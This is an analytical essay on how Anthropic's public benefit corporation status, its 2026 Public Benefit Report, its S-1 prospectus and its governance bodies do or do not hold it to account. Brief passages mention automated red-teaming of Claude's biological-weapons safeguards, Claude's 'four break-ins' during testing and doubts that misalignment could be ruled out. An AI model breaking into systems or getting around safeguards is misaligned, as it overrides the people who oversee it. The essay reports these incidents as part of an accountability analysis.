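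In practice, being a public benefit corporation mainly gives a company's directors more freedom. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on users too.

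Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. In its original 2021 wording, the company committed to AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Willison (2026) linked to the charter documents, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. Both versions are so broad that it is hard to think of a successful AI product that would clearly fail to qualify.

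At least every two years, the company must also give its stockholders a statement with four parts:

1. the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects;
2. the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress;
3. objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company has met the objectives;
4. an assessment of its success.

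The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so it can choose ones the company will easily meet. A board that measured progress by the number of charities using its product at a discount could report accurately without finding out whether the charities had helped anyone. A company's charter or bylaws can require it to publish the statement, issue it more often or use an outside standard or certification, but the law requires none of these, nor does it require an audit.

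Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue the company. If it were worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $20 billion, but stockholders now need only $2 million in shares. Winning would still be difficult, because the law protects any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it.

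People outside the company cannot sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, even if the company's conduct harms them. Someone harmed by a chatbot's bad advice may still have a claim under ordinary injury or consumer law, the kind of law that eight states are using against OpenAI.

### The five pillars

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides the company's purpose into five goals, or pillars, and assesses progress on each. Anthropic says it will publish the report every year, which goes beyond what the law requires on both timing and publication. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and president of the company, writes that she would not expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress "on faith" and promises "concrete proof".

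To prove that its work benefits people, a company has to show its effects on them. Economists and charities often separate these effects from activities (what an organisation does) and outputs (what its work directly produces). A grant to a clinic is an activity, a dashboard of the clinic's records is an output, and fewer deaths in childbirth are an effect.

A companion web page, also called Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, defines success for each pillar in one sentence. The next table pairs these definitions with examples from the report's foreword and Anthropic's other statements, matched to the pillars by subject.

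| Pillar | What success would look like | Example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | An automated system that looks for ways around Claude's safeguards | Output |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, and regulators enforce them | Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law | Activity |
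| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | Refusal to sell to companies based in China | Activity |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Unprecedented growth enables everyone to pursue a good life | An Ebola report that takes under an hour to write | Output |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | AI's benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere | $200 million to study and address AI's effects on workers | Activity |

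None of the five definitions includes a number or a date. Long-term aims often don't, but without intermediate targets nobody can tell whether a year's progress was good or poor. Anthropic sets such targets elsewhere. In February 2026 it committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran from April to September on its biological weapons safeguards.

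That goal had a deadline, a baseline and a definition of success that Anthropic could have failed to meet, although Anthropic itself judged the result. It is a narrow safety measure. The first pillar also requires an honest account of failures, which for 2026 would include Claude's four break-ins during testing and METR's view that Anthropic's methods could not confidently rule out misalignment.

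The second pillar depends mostly on other people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. Other groups also worked on the bill, so its passage does not measure Anthropic's contribution. Some of the company's lobbying may have had the opposite effect. It circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

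People who agree on the facts about democracy and stability may disagree about whether the outcomes are good. Many Chinese users of AI would not consider it a benefit for democracies to keep their lead in AI. The goal also suits Anthropic as an American company, because it gains if export controls hold back its Chinese rivals. Refusing to sell to companies based in China is more convincing evidence of commitment than supporting those controls, because it means turning away customers.

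Most of the examples in the foreword concern prosperity and flourishing. The Africa office of the World Health Organization now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour, instead of up to a full day. This comparison includes a baseline, but "up to a full day" describes the slowest earlier case, so the usual saving may be smaller. Faster reports matter if they lead health workers to isolate or vaccinate people sooner. The office could check this by comparing response times to new cases before and after the change.

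In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards. These showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762, fewer than 30%, had given birth with a health worker present. Some women may not have been due yet, or may have given birth at other clinics. The team is still investigating, so the dashboards have only identified a possible problem. If the team finds a real gap in care and more women then give birth with a health worker's help, Claude will have contributed to a large benefit.

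Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, and a worker in Colombia said that AI had allowed them to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. The worker described an actual effect, but the survey mainly asked about hopes. Because the respondents were Claude users, people who had given up on Claude or lost work because of it were less likely to take part.

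The last pillar calls for figures on distribution, such as how much people in the poorest countries gain. Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments*, a page about its work in health, science, education and economic opportunity, includes ambitious aims such as enabling every child to "read, write, and reason". Literacy tests in schools with and without Claude would show much more about progress towards that aim than a count of countries with at least some users.

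Anthropic also announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. After one such rise, a fund with 7% of the shares would be worth 10.5% of the baseline value, more than double the original 5%. The fund could become very large, but Anthropic would have to measure what the money achieves. Anthropic also chose to own the fund outright, which lets it switch between donating to charities and paying people directly but gives the fund less independence than a separate charity would have.

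The report closes with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026), so they have no financial reason to flatter it. But they are partly responsible for how the company performs, and writing a commentary does not require them to test the figures as an auditor would.

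### Did finding 33,000 software flaws help anyone?

The foreword also claims that "cyberdefenders" used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software "before attackers could exploit them". Attackers use such flaws to steal data or shut down hospitals, so the potential benefit is very large.

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Someone has to confirm that it is real, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it. Even then the fix prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. A rough estimate of the benefit would be:

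flaws kept from attackers = flaws found × share that are real × share that users fix in time × share that attackers would have used

The next table applies this to 33,000 flaws with invented shares.

| | Real | Users fix in time | Attackers would have used | Flaws kept from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate | 95% | 80% | 5% | About 1,250 |
| Middle estimate | 80% | 50% | 2% | About 260 |
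| Low estimate | 50% | 20% | 1% | 33 |

The high estimate is nearly 40 times the low one, although both start from the same headline figure. Even 33 could be a large benefit, because a single flaw in common software can expose thousands of organisations. The harm each flaw would have caused therefore matters as much as the number of flaws.

Anthropic could replace some of these guesses with data. *Frontier Red Team*, the page of the Anthropic group that studies the most dangerous abilities of the company's models, links to a dashboard on flaw disclosures and to a service that scans open-source software for maintainers who request it. For each flaw, the company could record when it was confirmed, reported and fixed. Outside experts could check a random sample of 400 flaws to estimate the share that are real to within five percentage points.

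The chance that attackers would have found a flaw is harder to estimate. One clue is how often somebody else independently reports the same flaw before maintainers fix it. If outsiders rediscover 10% of unfixed flaws within six months, attackers could plausibly find a similar share, whereas a rate near zero would suggest most of the flaws would have stayed hidden for some time.

If more maintainers request scans than Anthropic can handle at once, it could also choose at random which projects to scan first. It could then compare the scanned projects with those still waiting, counting the serious flaws that outsiders find or attackers exploit in each group. This would measure the effect of the whole service, including any drawbacks, such as volunteers spending so long on doubtful reports that they neglect other repairs.

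A complete account would also subtract the help that AI gives attackers, since a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Anthropic's count covers only the help to defenders. It is still a useful measure of output, and the next edition of the report would be more convincing if it included the number of flaws that users had fixed.

### The prospectus

The rules for a prospectus are much stricter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, had to include annual accounts audited by an outside firm, although companies may leave more recent interim figures unaudited. If the final version contains a material false statement or omission, people who bought the shares can sue. Acting in good faith is almost no defence for the company, while its directors and the banks selling the shares must generally show that they investigated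 with reasonable care to avoid liability.

This liability covers the text as well as the accounts, so a false description of Anthropic's safety procedures could be as costly as a false revenue figure. But no auditor checks that description, and the prospectus cover states that the SEC has not vouched for the document's accuracy.

The Public Benefit Report carries less legal risk than the prospectus. Investors suing over a false statement in the report would usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A specific figure, such as the 33,000 flaws, could support a claim if it were false and important to investors, but courts generally treat broad optimism about human flourishing as too vague to be false.

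Even an audited company can look profitable or unprofitable depending on how profit is defined. Lévesque (2026) reported in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that an amended filing showed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He also dismissed a reported "loss" of $80 billion, which arose because Anthropic had to revalue some of its debt when the company's value rose. Readers can reconcile these results because accounting rules define each one, but no such rules connect a faster Ebola report to 33,000 software flaws, or either to the long-term benefit of humanity.

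According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reports that the company's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI development, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Slowing this work to try to solve the first pillar's safety problems would therefore conflict directly with the business plan.

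### Who can halt a release

Rohan Sharma's Fortune article *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) examines who could make Anthropic miss a revenue target for the sake of safety. The next table draws on his account of the company's filing, its trust agreement and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks.

| Who | Role | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
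| Frontier Red Team | Before each release, it analyses abilities that could help cyberattackers | It informs the decision but does not make it |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate | The chief executive also answers for revenue |
| Board | A committee helps oversee safety, and the full board must approve some risk reports | Its approval is mandatory only in certain cases |
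| Long-Term Benefit Trust | It elects most directors and must approve the same risk reports as the board | Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch |
| Outside shareholders | Those with at least 10% of certain voting shares can sue to enforce the trust agreement | They must hold that stake for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit |

The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Requiring their approval is sensible here because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything its rivals had done. In other cases the decision rests mainly with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

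A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is a strong check on outside investors who want faster growth, but it has less power over the people who run Anthropic.

The policy has also become less strict. In a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the third version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some force, since a rigid rule might stop a careful company while careless ones continued, but the change leaves outsiders with no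 fixed point at which Anthropic must stop.

Rohan Sharma proposes that boards decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers one and who can override it. He also proposes that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic could afford such a delay. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand. If delaying a model cost it 10% of a quarter's revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or 1.3% of the money it had on hand. The pressure against a delay is more likely to come from Anthropic's commitment to roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and from its share price, which a delay would probably lower and on which much of its staff's wealth depends.

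### The critics and Amodei's reply

Experts interviewed by the Associated Press objected that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its own benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their safeguards under competition from open Chinese models that answer almost any question. The publicly traded public benefit corporations the story names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller, so their experience offers little guidance.

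Another Fortune article, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), reports that risk warnings make up nearly a third of the 240,000-word prospectus. The filing presents job losses and rogue agents as risks to Anthropic rather than to the people they would hurt. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills. Anthropic's study of disempowerment did not count lost skills by themselves either.

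Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm to people other than investors. A prospectus reasonably addresses investors, since that is its purpose, but the statement Delaware requires must already cover the interests of people whom a company materially affects. Anthropic could do much of what Chakravorti asks if its next Public Benefit Report included the harms it has measured, such as the share of conversations in which Claude confirmed false beliefs. His complaint that the company's disclosures describe effort more than results fits most of the examples in the table of pillars.

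Lévesque, a law professor, goes further in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. She compares Google, a conventional company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal form, because AI requires so much capital.

Amodei made the best case against this view in his reply to Calvin. He listed decisions from the previous year that he said had been good for safety and costly for Anthropic, including the delay of its Mythos model, a dispute with the US Department of War, and strict filters against biological weapons, which can also block legitimate researchers. He argued more broadly that a company at the frontier can set a standard that others have to match. This gives Anthropic a safety reason to stay competitive, but it also makes it hard to tell whether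 the company is pursuing growth to serve its mission or as an end in itself.

If even one of these decisions was a real sacrifice, Lévesque's "any" is too strong. Mowshowitz accepts that they came at substantial cost, though he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Neither side gives amounts. Anthropic could publish estimates of the revenue it gave up with each decision, along with the decisions in which it put revenue first. Calvin's list would be a good source for those. It includes agreements for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, which Amodei regards as ordinary business.

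### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so on a two-year schedule its first statement to stockholders is due in the autumn of 2027. It does not have to publish that statement, and no OpenAI report comparable to Anthropic's is known. OpenAI's charter goes further than Anthropic's stated purpose by declaring that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but that declaration does not give the public a right to sue.

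As a non-profit, OpenAI had to file public returns with the US tax authorities. In 2016 it told them that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit everyone. Anthropic has never had to file such returns, as Willison points out, but the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI still does. The foundation's returns can show how it spends its money, but they are not designed to show how ChatGPT affects its users.

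OpenAI has published better evidence about particular products than the examples in Anthropic's foreword. Its study with Penda Health randomly assigned clinicians and counted their errors, and its estimates of distress among ChatGPT's users at least addressed an uncomfortable subject. But OpenAI chose each topic and when to publish. When its board has to set objectives and report facts about progress toward them, it will also have to decide whether to mention the later trial at Penda, which found no significant benefit to patients.
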